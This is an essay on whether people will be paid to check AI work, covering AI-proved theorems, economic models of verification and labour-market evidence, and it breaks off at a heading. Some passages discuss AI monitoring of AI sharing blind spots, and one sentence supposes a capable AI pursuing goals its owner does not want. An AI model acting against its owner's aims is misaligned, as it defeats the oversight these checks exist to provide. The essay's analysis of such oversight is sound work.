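In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They believe companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) lists Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska among the signatories.

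One defence of this position is that people want understanding for its own sake. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. Someone who agrees can accept every computer-checked proof and still think most of the work is left to do.

Fukui gives a more practical defence. Fukui argues that methods "only travel through minds", so nobody can apply the ideas in the Riemann proof to other problems unless someone understands why it works. Fukui calls this missing understanding an understanding debt. But the proof is some evidence against the claim. Alpöge set out to adapt a method from a neighbouring area, and by Alpöge's account Claude made the decisive choice. If AI can apply ideas from one problem to another, human understanding may not be needed for the next theorem. The first defence would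 still hold, but understanding would then be something people value for themselves rather than a means to further results.

AI may also do much of the explaining. Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, a rewrite had cut it to about 113,000 lines, and AI agents had produced a commentary on each part of the shorter version. A 265-page guide for human readers still took 13 claims in the central argument for granted, and mathematicians proposed a joint project to produce a readable proof. AI will probably get better at this. Liu describes a camp that already considers doing mathematics by hand a waste of time, the opposite extreme from those who reject AI in the field altogether. People would still have to read an excellent AI explanation to learn from it, but that would be closer to studying than to doing paid work.

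The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer check is not enough to win it. The rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui argues that these rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) replies, in effect, that the principles remain valid and concern both correctness and the acceptance "that flows from understanding". The need for acceptance gives a solver a financial reason to want an explanation of the proof, but the rules don't promise a share of the prize money to the person who writes it.

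### Credit and pay

The Leiden Declaration, which has thousands of signatories, reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). But OpenAI lists itself as the author of its papers, and Anthropic lists Claude. The dispute matters for pay because universities hire and promote people largely on the results that bear their names. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems were always a by-product of mathematical work, and that the field's economics had long wrongly treated them as its product. A guide to somebody else's proof isn't a theorem, so writing one currently does little for a career, even if it is what other mathematicians most need.

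Much of the checking is unpaid. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) opposed a Caltech event for which Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply two million dollars in AI credits to people trying to solve research problems. It complains that mathematicians then have to verify, publicise and sometimes discredit AI results, and that this work goes "uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged". The letter is a protest and does not survey who gets paid. But the first checks of the Riemann proof also relied on dozens of people running it on their own machines, and Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a website that a professor built with a few friends and colleagues to examine AI results.

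Other checking is part of a salaried job. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) used AI to prove several technical lemmas one at a time, and its authors reviewed each proof before including it. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) says its authors verified every AI-assisted proof and take full responsibility for the paper. A university pays for this work indirectly, as it does for refereeing, but it isn't hiring anyone as a checker.

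Buzzard's grant shows how quickly a paid task can disappear. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a British research council is funding him for five years to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and Claude agents finished one in 11 days. A comment on Hacker News (2026) quotes Buzzard's reply that he still has work to do, because he also promised to contribute to Lean's library, Mathlib. Any definitions he contributes that others can trust may be worth more now, because AI produces many more theorems that depend on such definitions.

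### Fields without a proof checker

Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that the people who wrote the declaration see similar problems in other academic fields and in creative industries. Other fields clearly face the flood of submissions too, since arXiv's limit applies to many of them, but they lack a check as reliable as the one computers provide for proofs. As Fukui notes, whether a medical claim is right depends on data and measurements as well as on the argument. A program can rerun the analysis, but it can't establish from the spreadsheet that a clinic recorded its patients' symptoms properly. People may therefore keep more of the checking in medicine than in mathematics, though the trials of doctors working with AI give reason to doubt that they will always do it well.

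The work of stating what is to be proved carries over only partly to other fields. Mathematicians can write a definition once and use it in thousands of theorems, and experts agree on what a famous problem means long before anyone solves it. A company ordering a market analysis has to work out what it wants each time, and often discovers this only after seeing a draft. This leaves people more to do for each piece of work, but that work is mostly the client deciding what it wants, which an outside checker could not sell as a service.

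Demand for understanding is probably weaker outside mathematics. Many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true even after a computer has confirmed it. A firm that buys sales forecasts may be content if they have usually been right. It has more reason to pay for an explanation when it must choose between actions the forecasts don't cover, or when a customer or a court can demand reasons for a decision.

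## What do economic models say about the value of human checking?

To choose what to do, a firm needs a forecast and also needs to know how much it would gain or lose from each choice. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, call working out these gains and losses "judgment", and ask what happens to its value when AI makes prediction cheap. In their model, only some judgment is a complement of AI, meaning that cheaper AI raises its value, so the common hope that people with judgment will earn more as AI gets cheaper is only partly right.

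### When better predictions make judgment more valuable

Suppose a company can keep its current product and earn $50 million, or launch a new one that earns $80 million if demand is high and nothing if demand is low. High and low demand are equally likely, so without a forecast the launch earns $40 million on average and the company keeps the old product. The launch may also have a hidden advantage that would add $40 million when demand is high, or a hidden flaw that would take away the same amount.

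Without a forecast, noticing the advantage leads the company to launch, because the launch is then worth $60 million on average. Noticing the flaw doesn't change the decision, since the company wasn't going to launch anyway. If a perfect forecast shows high demand, the company launches whether or not it has noticed the advantage. But noticing the flaw now saves it $10 million, because the old product would earn $50 million and the flawed one only $40 million. Better prediction therefore makes it less valuable to notice hidden opportunities and more valuable to notice hidden costs.

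Checking a proposal mostly means looking for hidden costs, and better prediction makes that skill more valuable. But if someone is equally good at noticing hidden costs and hidden gains, better prediction makes their judgment more valuable only when the possible loss from the risky choice is more than twice the possible gain. In this example, the company could lose 50 or gain 30 compared with keeping the old product. The loss is less than twice the gain, so the forecast makes such a person's judgment less valuable. Agrawal and colleagues also show that people with limited attention should leave some decisions to the machine, even where their own judgment would improve them, so they can focus on the decisions where it matters most.

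Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, apply the idea to AI tools that help people carry out a task. "Opportunity judgment" is now the ability to see what to improve next. If γ is the chance of finding another improvement each time and M is what each one is worth after the effort of making it, the whole process is worth

γM / (1 − γ).

If a tool doubles M from 1 to 2, a worker with a γ of 0.5 gains 1 and a worker with a γ of 0.8 gains 4. Better tools therefore always raise the value of this ability. "Payoff judgment" is knowing what to do once the situation is clear, as when a doctor chooses a treatment for a known disease. Better tools also make this judgment more valuable, unless people with the tool put in so much less effort that the results get worse.

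Both papers are mainly about deciding what to do, so they make a stronger case for paying people to set goals than for paying them to tell good work from bad.

### Two costs and four zones of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to acquire much of the judgment that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. But they think people's time for checking will stay scarce, because a manager who can recognise good work from one agent still can't examine the work of a hundred at once.

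For each task they compare two costs. The cost to automate is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, and A and P are the stocks of public and proprietary knowledge. More computing power or more data lowers this cost. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the feedback latency and S is the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out without waiting for it.

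A task is cheap to automate if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage. It is affordable to verify if the cost of checking it, c_H, is below B, the most that anyone will pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people can check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody can afford to check it |
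| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and others can hardly judge it |

Suppose AI can do 60 out of 100 tasks cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 35 tasks are in both groups. Only those 35 tasks are in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap, which is the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify, is 60 − 50, or 10 points. But AI can cheaply do 25 tasks that people can't afford to verify. The gap is smaller than 25 because it subtracts the 15 tasks in the artisan zone, which people can afford to verify but AI can't do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which stops mattering if AI eventually does almost every task cheaply, as they expect.

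For example, a checker might earn $100 an hour and have an experience score of 10, and AI might do each of two tasks for $20. The first task is a small code fix, which shows within half an hour whether it works. Verifying it costs 100 × 0.5 / 10 = $5. The second is advice on where to build a factory, which takes three years, or about 6,000 working hours, to prove right or wrong. Verifying it costs 100 × 6,000 / 10 = $60,000. If the budget for each check is $1,000, the code fix is in the safe industrial zone and the factory advice is in the runaway risk zone. A checker on the same wage would need more than 60 times the experience to verify the advice within budget.

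Catalini and colleagues say that the budget for checking can depend on the stakes, but their formulas use the same budget for every task. This exaggerates how many tasks will go unchecked, because tasks with slow feedback often have the most at stake. A firm about to spend $50 million on a factory, for example, might pay $60,000 to avoid a mistake.

Most of the $60,000 is a charge for staying responsible until the outcome is clear, since an expert might examine the advice in two days for $1,600. Catalini and colleagues intend to include this charge, but their formula doesn't show whether a buyer would be paying for the skill to examine the work or for the money to cover losses from a mistake. A check also doesn't have to take longer when feedback latency is longer. The graders in OpenAI's study of office work spent less than two hours on products whose real worth might take months to show.

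### Why checking gains value in this model

Catalini and colleagues divide labour into measurable work, which AI can take over, and non-measurable work, which includes steering AI and checking what it does. They combine the two in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard form in economics that multiplies its inputs:

effective labour = N^(1−α) × M^α.

N is non-measurable work and M is measurable work. M includes AI work only if people can verify it. If α is 0.5 and M grows a hundredfold, an extra hour of checking contributes ten times as much as before.

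This result depends on the choice of function. If output were the sum of the two kinds of work, an extra hour of checking would add the same amount however much AI work there was. Catalini and colleagues say they chose Cobb–Douglas because it is easy to work with and captures the idea that the two are complements. Because the model assumes they are complements, it can't be evidence for it.

Human checking is also scarce partly by definition. When a check becomes measurable, as when a test suite replaces a reviewer, it counts as execution in the model. Whatever automatic checks can't do counts as non-measurable work and looks scarce, however good those checks become. In mathematics, for example, Lean's kernel can confirm a proof, so that step is now execution, but people still compare the formal statement with its intended meaning. Each hour of that work may be very valuable, but there may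 be few paid hours of it.

The model also keeps α fixed, so non-measurable work always contributes the same share of effective labour. That share would presumably shrink as more work became measurable. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

Catalini expects a lot of work to become measurable. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says it is "mostly cope" when people claim that taste or judgment protects their work from AI. Catalini makes exceptions for frontier research, consensus-based work such as politics, and deciding what is worth caring about. Most of the checking that firms need today falls outside these exceptions.

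### What if AI makes checking cheaper?

Catalini and colleagues also consider a version in which firms use whichever check is cheaper, a person's or an AI's:

c_H = min(w × t / S, ξ / K),

where ξ is a constant that sets the cost of an AI check and K is again computing power. As K grows, the AI check becomes the cheaper one for more and more tasks, and the measurability gap appears to close.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI only appears to verify the work, because the checker shares blind spots with the AI it checks. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that Catalini calls the result a false sense of confidence. In the model, a penalty for correlated errors makes AI systems drift away from what people want. They assume that the penalty is large but don't estimate it.

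The evidence supports a milder version of their answer. Language models repeat many of one another's mistakes, but in the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the second still exposes seven in ten of the first one's mistakes. A proof checker shares none of the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. Cheaper AI checks could therefore replace much of the human checking that firms now need, while missing some errors that a person would catch.

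Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, which would lower the cost of human checks too. Whether the gap widens then depends on which of the two costs falls faster. The claim that the cost of verification will fall more slowly is an assumption about human limits, and better tools could overturn it.

*Theory Slop*, a blog post about the paper, objects that an AI with as much judgment as the model assumes wouldn't need a person to check its work. This isn't quite right, because a very capable AI could still pursue something its owner doesn't want. But the objection does apply to honest mistakes, which are what most paid checkers would be looking for.

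### When AI can do all the essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a very different conclusion about pay because it assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, including checking. It also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo's model separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He suggests energy production and logistics as examples of bottleneck work, and hospitality and the arts as examples of supplementary work. In the model, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. If one kind were left to people, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, until it became so valuable that automating it was worth almost any amount of computing power.

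People can go on doing bottleneck work alongside AI, but their wage tends towards

A × (computing power needed to do the same work),

where A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. If it takes 1,000 units to replace an hour of checking and each unit is worth 5 cents, a checker earns $50 an hour. In the long run A settles at a constant level, so the wage stops growing even though the economy doesn't.

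Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero. Suppose all the workers in an economy can together do as much as 100 data centres. Workers then receive at most half of all income if the economy has 100 data centres, and at most 1 percent if it has 10,000.

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because some of them could always set up an economy without AI and produce what they used to. This result assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. It also concerns total wages, so people in a particular occupation, such as checkers, could still earn less.

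Catalini and colleagues argue that the economy will still need people, because AI output adds no value unless someone has verified it. Restrepo assumes that AI can do the verifying too. Their conclusions about pay differ because they disagree about whether verification requires people.

| What verification is like | What happens to checkers' pay |
|---|---|
| Growth depends on it, and no amount of computing power can replace the people who do it | It rises as output grows, as in Catalini and colleagues' model |
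| Growth depends on it, and AI can do it at some finite cost | It tends towards the cost of the computing power that would replace the checker |
| Growth doesn't depend on it | People may keep the work, but that same cost limits what they can earn |

Checkers will gain permanently only if growth depends on some checking that AI can't do at any price. Being better or cheaper than AI now isn't enough. The experiments on human-AI teams give little sign that such checking exists. When people improved on the AI's work, they usually had information it lacked or handled part of the task that it did badly, and developers can remove both advantages. A law requiring a person's approval could create such checking, but legislators could repeal it.

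Both models could also be right at different times. Restrepo considers a transition in which computing power is plentiful but automating more tasks requires new methods. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do then earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as AI can do the last of those tasks. Checkers might therefore earn very good money for some years and then take a sudden pay cut.

### When buyers stop inspecting

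Scarce checkers earn more only if buyers keep paying for checks. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, describes how they might stop. A buyer can choose between work by someone who has spent years learning the subject and cheap work that is mostly AI-generated. Inspecting it is worthwhile only if

g × Δq > c,

where g is how reliably an inspection tells the two apart, Δq is how much more the careful work is worth, and c is the cost of the inspection.

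Suppose a careful market report is worth $1,000 to a buyer, a cheap one is worth $400, and an inspection costs $200. If g is 0.5, inspecting gains the buyer half of the $600 difference, or $300, which is more than the inspection costs. If AI reports come to look so much like careful ones that g falls to 0.3, the gain falls to $180 and the buyer stops inspecting.

Without inspections, every report sells for the average value. If half the reports are careful, the price is $700, so anyone who spends $800 producing a careful report leaves the market. If only a fifth of the remaining reports are careful, the price falls to $520, and those who spend $600 leave too. The price can keep falling until it is close to $400 and hardly any careful reports are left. Economists call this adverse selection, and the classic example is the market for used cars.

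In this model, people can stop earning anything from checking when it becomes harder, even though careful work is still worth more. The same happens in Catalini and colleagues' runaway risk zone, where checks cost more than anyone will pay. Checkers gain from being scarce only on tasks where someone has a large enough budget to pay them.

Cao's mechanism works only if careful human work is better than AI work. If AI work is just as good, the quality difference Δq is zero and buyers lose nothing by not inspecting. When buyers in Cao's model do inspect, they look for signs of long human learning, which is only a proxy for quality.

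Cao sorts fields by how far checking has broken down. Clinicians still review AI-written medical documents because mistakes could harm patients. Courts penalise lawyers who file citations that an AI invented, which makes a careless brief much riskier and checking worthwhile again. In science, the number of papers has overwhelmed reviewers. Of 300 papers examined from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, at least 50 contained invented citations that three to five reviewers had missed. Online platforms usually pay for the attention a work attracts, regardless of how it was made. These cases show where checks work and where they fail, but they don't show careful producers leaving the market, which is the model's main prediction.

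ICLR also shows that demand for checking can rise without raising pay. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, yet each paper has still received about four reviews since 2021. One reason is that from 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026.

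Gan gives a formula for what happens when nobody can add reviewers so quickly. If machines can check a share m of the work and people have time for a share v of the rest, the share that receives a check is

m + (1 − m)v.

If machines can check 20 percent of the work (m = 0.2) and people check half of the rest (v = 0.5), 60 percent of the work gets checked. If the amount of work doubles and the number of checkers doesn't, v halves and the share checked falls to 40 percent. If machines can check everything, the extra work makes no difference. A large increase in AI output therefore adds to the load on human checkers only where machines can't do the checking.

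### Have jobs moved towards evaluation?

If AI were already raising the value of checking, occupations that mostly involve evaluating work might be growing faster than those that mostly involve producing it. To test this, Gan used a language model to score how far each of 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, involves producing or evaluating. Four people who scored 200 of the tasks differed by an average of 24 points out of 100, but the model's scores agreed well with their combined view.

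Employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations that involve more producing. But Gan found this in every period examined from 2012 onwards, and the pattern didn't change significantly after 2022, so it isn't evidence that generative AI had an effect. The pattern also comes mostly from differences between broad groups of occupations, and is much weaker within those groups.

Rising demand for evaluators alone doesn't explain the wage data either. Between 2019 and 2025, average pay grew faster in occupations that involve more producing. This could be because their lowest-paid workers left, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay increased.

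### Where future checkers would come from

People often learn to judge work by first doing it themselves. Catalini and colleagues argue that if AI takes over the routine work that juniors do, fewer people will gain the experience to check AI later. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, the stock of experience changes each year by

T + P − dS,

where T is the time people spend on work that AI could take over, P is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. The stock settles at S = (T + P)/d.

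Suppose experience fades by 10 percent a year and people spend 50 percent of their time on such work and none on simulated practice. Their stock of experience, S, settles at 5. If AI cuts the time they spend on the work to 10 percent, S falls towards 1 and the cost of verifying eventually rises fivefold. After ten years, S is about 2.5 and the cost has doubled. To prevent this, people would have to spend 40 percent of their time on simulated practice.

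The calculation assumes wages stay the same. But elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues suggest that top experts' pay may rise faster than their speed at checking. If it does, their formula implies that a loss of experience makes checking cheaper, the opposite of what they argue. The problem is that S stands for both one person's experience and the experience available in the whole economy. The argument would be sounder if a general shortage of experts raised what each expert could charge.

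Even if the loop breaks, the effect will take a long time to appear. Gan points out that today's senior evaluators started their careers years ago, so a fall in hiring now won't reduce their number until the missing juniors would have become senior. In Gan's illustration, 3.3 percent of seniors leave each year, and half of the decline takes another 21 years after that first delay. By then AI may be doing much more of the checking. Fewer juniors would eventually mean fewer seniors in almost any model. The distinctive prediction is that each remaining senior would also check less well for lack of practice, and nobody can test that yet.

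### Evidence on young workers

Researchers already have data on whether firms are hiring fewer young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI*, the Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 has fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no clear drop in the total number employed. According to Head Topics (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

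Gan describes two more studies whose findings differ. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the résumés of about 65 million American workers. At firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because more left. Senior employment showed no such change. But Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI tend to be jobs people can do from home. When they accounted for remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

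Young people in jobs exposed to AI seem to be doing worse in the United States and France, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. None of these studies followed people long enough to see who would have become a good checker. A firm could also hire fewer juniors and train each one better.

### Losing skills and practising them

Experienced people could also lose the ability to check if they rely on AI for too long. Margondai and colleagues review the best-known case, a study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. After the doctors began using AI routinely, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. Critics note that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly. The study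 is a reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the drop.

According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. People supervising AI need those same abilities. By contrast, reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But students still do the reasoning themselves when they use a calculator, which may not be true of people who use a language model.

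In the Farsight interview, Catalini proposes simulated practice as the remedy. Juniors would meet many unusual cases and get quick feedback, so they would gain experience faster than they would have in a junior job. This is plausible, especially where real mistakes are rare or take years to show. But no trial supports it yet, and training in evaluating AI output wasn't enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

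Catalini and colleagues also concede that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can learn the task from it too. Simulated practice would therefore work best for the checks that AI is most likely to take over, and people would still need real cases to learn the rest.

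## Are people paid to check AI work, and for their skill or for their signature?

Someone may hire a checker to find mistakes or to take responsibility for them. Suppose an AI draws the plans for a house extension, and the city requires a licensed engineer's signature on them. The owner pays the engineer partly to find faults and partly for the signature. If the AI stopped making mistakes, the owner would no longer need the engineer's skill but would still need the signature. Most available pay figures are for people hired for their skill.

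### Cleaning up AI work

The best-known sign of demand comes from Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace, where job listings for correcting AI work rose 87 percent between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide. The Guardian reported the figure, which is based on the company's internal data, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* gives the details. Among rival marketplaces, Upwork reported 70 percent more jobs fixing AI output than a year earlier, and Fiverr counted over 20 times as many searches for "AI cleanup" in 2026 as in 2023.

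All three companies earn money from freelance work, and they measured different things. Freelancer.com searched for phrases such as "correct AI" and "AI error", so its count may include jobs repairing AI software. The count would also grow if clients just mentioned AI more often. None of the figures measures how many listings led to a hire or what the work paid.

More clean-up work doesn't mean more freelance work overall. A study in Management Science, cited by Search Engine Journal, found that posts for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation fell 21 percent relative to less exposed jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. The average project on Freelancer.com drew 54 bids in 2025, 8 percent more than the year before, so clients have little reason to raise their offers.

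Freelancers say the offers are low. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes. At Van Linda's rate of $65 an hour, $500 pays for about half an hour per picture. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. At that pace, the $500 job would have paid $11 to $19 an hour.

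Experience may not help freelancers charge more. A working paper described in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* suggests that where AI can do much of the work, clients choose freelancers more by price and less by experience.

Most of this work is repair, which is closer to producing than to checking. A client who posts such a job has usually noticed that something is wrong but can't fix it. The freelancers disagree about how long the work will last. An Australian editor expects much of it to disappear within five to ten years, and a Spanish designer thinks AI will match her at logos and packaging in a year or two.

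### Checking inside ordinary jobs

Far more people check AI output as part of a job they already have. An often-quoted figure, 6.4 hours a week spent making AI usable, comes from Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). Glean, which sells AI tools for offices, surveyed 6,000 full-time computer workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Only 2.2 of those hours go to supervising the AI's output, which is checking in the strict sense. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes another 2.3 hours to giving the AI context, 1.7 to correcting its mistakes and the small remainder to other tasks.

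These are workers' own estimates, and people misjudge how AI affects their time, as METR's first trial showed. Glean also sells software for supplying AI with context, the largest item on the list. But the survey suggests that employers pay for checking without managing it. Glean says the work has no dedicated budget or owner. Among AI users, 41 percent said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain, and 12 percent said they deliver output they believe is wrong.

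In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked survey answers to official Danish payroll records to find out whether such work raises pay. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and teachers. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 8 percent of those whose employers did not. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was reviewing quality or dealing with ethics and compliance. For many teachers, the new work meant detecting homework that AI had written.

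None of this showed up in earnings. Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but that gap existed before ChatGPT. It didn't change after the launch, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2 percent.

That limit alone doesn't rule out a premium for checkers. If 17 percent of users have new tasks and about a third of those tasks involve reviewing, perhaps 6 percent of users have become reviewers. A 10 percent raise for all of them would lift average earnings by only 0.6 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no gain among workers with new AI-related tasks, which is better evidence against a premium, although they didn't separate reviewers from the rest. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation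 than for other workers, but that growth came with a new job and wasn't a reward for checking. The records end in December 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now.

### Experts who grade work for AI developers

AI developers pay much more for people's judgment of AI output. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, explains that code can be tested by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work.

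One of these workers, called Katya in the article, lost her work in content marketing to AI. She then joined a project run by Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. Several hundred people there were writing possible user questions, ideal answers, and lists of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and others reviewed the results.

Several sources have collected advertised pay for this work. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) cites a Business Insider report on a Mercor project, and Fortune (2026) looked at Mercor's listings. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites figures from Bloomberg. The job board AITraining.jobs collects listings from dozens of platforms. It publishes overall median pay in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* and compares platforms in *The AI Training Rate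 Card*.

| Who collected the figures | Date | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, via Ngo | November 2025 | $21 on a large Mercor project; $16 on the project offered after it ended |
| Fortune, from Mercor's listings and website | January 2026 | $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts; Mercor's claimed average is $86 |
| Bloomberg, via PYMNTS | October 2026 | Up to $400 for civil rights lawyers, $170 for physicists in one specialty, up to $120 for software engineers |
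| AITraining.jobs, all listings | December 2026 | Median of $50 across 3,262 rates |
| AITraining.jobs, law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | December 2026 | Medians from $24 to $300, depending on the platform |

The $400 rate is eight times the median. Pay also depends on the platform. The median for medicine and nursing is $180 an hour on one platform and $37 on another.

None of these sources tracks pay for the same work over time, so they can't show directly how better models have changed it. They suggest that demand has moved towards harder work. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes a shift during 2026 from routine labelling to professionals paid $100 an hour or more. The newsletter Breaking Even also reports that offshore pricing and automation are displacing general work while expert work is booming, though it may earn commissions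 from some of its job links. If both are right, pay for judging a given kind of work falls once models can do that work, and developers then look for people who can judge something harder.

Few people seem to make a living from this work. Mercor claims to pay experts about $2 million a day, or $14 million a week, and according to 凤凰网 it says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That is roughly $470 each a week, or five to six hours of work at the claimed average rate, though the estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months. The work is also insecure. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

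Developers are paying these workers for their skill. The managers never told Katya whose AI she was training, and no user of that AI could hold her responsible for its answers. An automatic grader can apply the criteria that she and the others wrote to any number of answers, so the amount of this work depends on how many new skills developers want to teach the AI, and only loosely on how much it produces.

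### What the law requires of a signature

Lawyers are responsible for what they file, no matter who or what wrote it. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing made for a client. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Guidance from the American Bar Association in 2024 also holds lawyers responsible for work they do with AI, though how much they have to check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for the time spent reviewing a draft, but not for the time the AI saved.

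In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a filing without reading any of the court decisions it cited. His colleague Steven Schwartz had researched the case, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, but couldn't sign because he wasn't admitted to practise in that court. Schwartz had used ChatGPT, which invented several of the decisions. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges falsely named in the invented decisions.

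The fine alone gives lawyers only a modest reason to check. If an hour spent looking up the citations costs $300, a $5,000 fine justifies the check only when the chance of being fined is above 6 percent. A damaged reputation, a claim by the client or the loss of a licence could cost the lawyer far more.

A court deciding a negligence claim against a doctor generally asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the circumstances. An AI's recommendation may be one of those circumstances, but it doesn't automatically excuse the doctor. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

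The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard their output or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't require a person to check every output. It comes closest to that for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border control.

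The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Even the original start date comes after 2025 and early 2026, so the duties can hardly explain the demand for checkers in that period.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, call this kind of work "accountability labor", which buyers value because the worker bears the risk of being wrong. They argue that an AI could match a lawyer's or doctor's output and still not replace them, because it would also have to take on their liability. Licensing therefore guarantees some demand for these professionals' signatures, but not a minimum price for each one. If AI lets one engineer sign ten times as many plans, there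 may be work for far fewer engineers even if the law still requires their signatures.

### Responsibility without control

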